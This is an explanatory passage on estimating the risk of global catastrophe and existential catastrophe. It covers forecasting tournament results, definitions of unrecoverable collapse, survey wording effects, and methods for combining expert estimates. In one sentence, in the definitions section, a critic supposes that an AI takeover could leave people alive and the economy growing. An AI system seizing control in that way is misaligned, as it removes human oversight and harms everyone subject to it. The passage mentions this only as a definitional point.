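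Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People who did well on them were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than people who did badly. The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to distrust their expectations of slow progress, but it does not show how dangerous fast progress would be. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change. Applied to global collapse, that rule would be right every year until a collapse happened.

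Even a century of observation would do little to show which estimates are accurate. An estimate of a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century implies a 91 per cent chance of a century without one, while an estimate of 20 per cent implies an 80 per cent chance. If no catastrophe happened, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.14 to 1.

To encourage careful answers without waiting that long, the tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best were less worried on average. The five best-scoring AI experts gave a median chance of an AI catastrophe of 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for AI experts overall. But five people are a tiny sample, and predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events. Superforecasters were better at predicting forecasts mainly because they were good at predicting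 those of other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together.

### Definitions and methods

The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) found thresholds for a global catastrophe ranging from 10 million deaths to 10 per cent of humanity, an eightyfold difference. Permanence is even harder to define. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that writers on the subject rarely define recovery. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. According to Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the project defined "unrecoverable collapse" as world output staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population staying below a million, for at least a million years. A trillion dollars is roughly the size of the world economy before industrialisation.

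That test is demanding, because a world that remained at the level of the Roman Empire for 100,000 years and then industrialised would count as having recovered. One critic expected only about a quarter of existential catastrophes caused by AI to meet the definition of extinction or unrecoverable collapse, because an AI takeover could leave some people alive and the economy growing. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. When the institute asked the same participants how likely it was that more than 60 per cent of humans would die within five years at some point before 2100, the median answers were 32 per cent from the worried group and 1 per cent from the sceptics.

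Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also change the answers. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts expected machines to match humans at all tasks by 2047, but not to automate all human jobs until 2116. If answers to such similar questions differ by 69 years, a median estimate of 5 per cent for something as unfamiliar as collapse could easily have been 1 or 15 per cent with different wording.

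Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of catastrophic and existential risks. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues also rated ten estimation methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and each method scored low on at least one criterion. Extrapolation from past events scored low for rigour. Ord and MacAskill based their figures on individual opinion, which scored low to medium for rigour and very low for its treatment of uncertainty. Averaging many opinions helps, but people in the same field often share the same biases.

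They also warn against multiplying medians from separate questions. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 10 and 40 per cent, and the chance that it would cause collapse at 50, 5 and 20 per cent. The medians are 10 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 2 per cent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 1, 0.5 and 8 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent. A survey should therefore ask each person for all the probabilities and multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

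Baum replied that researchers have to trade rigour against ease of use. Beard and colleagues, in a response quoted in the forum post *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, accepted this but argued that the field could easily improve on both. They favour structured methods in which experts give reasons, see anonymous summaries of other people's reasons and then revise their answers.

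Experts' answers can depend a lot on how they are questioned. In an unpublished study, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they doubted that it could ever happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still ruled it out, arguing that public health measures would always be sufficient. None was willing to be quoted, because they feared that even discussing such an event would damage their reputations.
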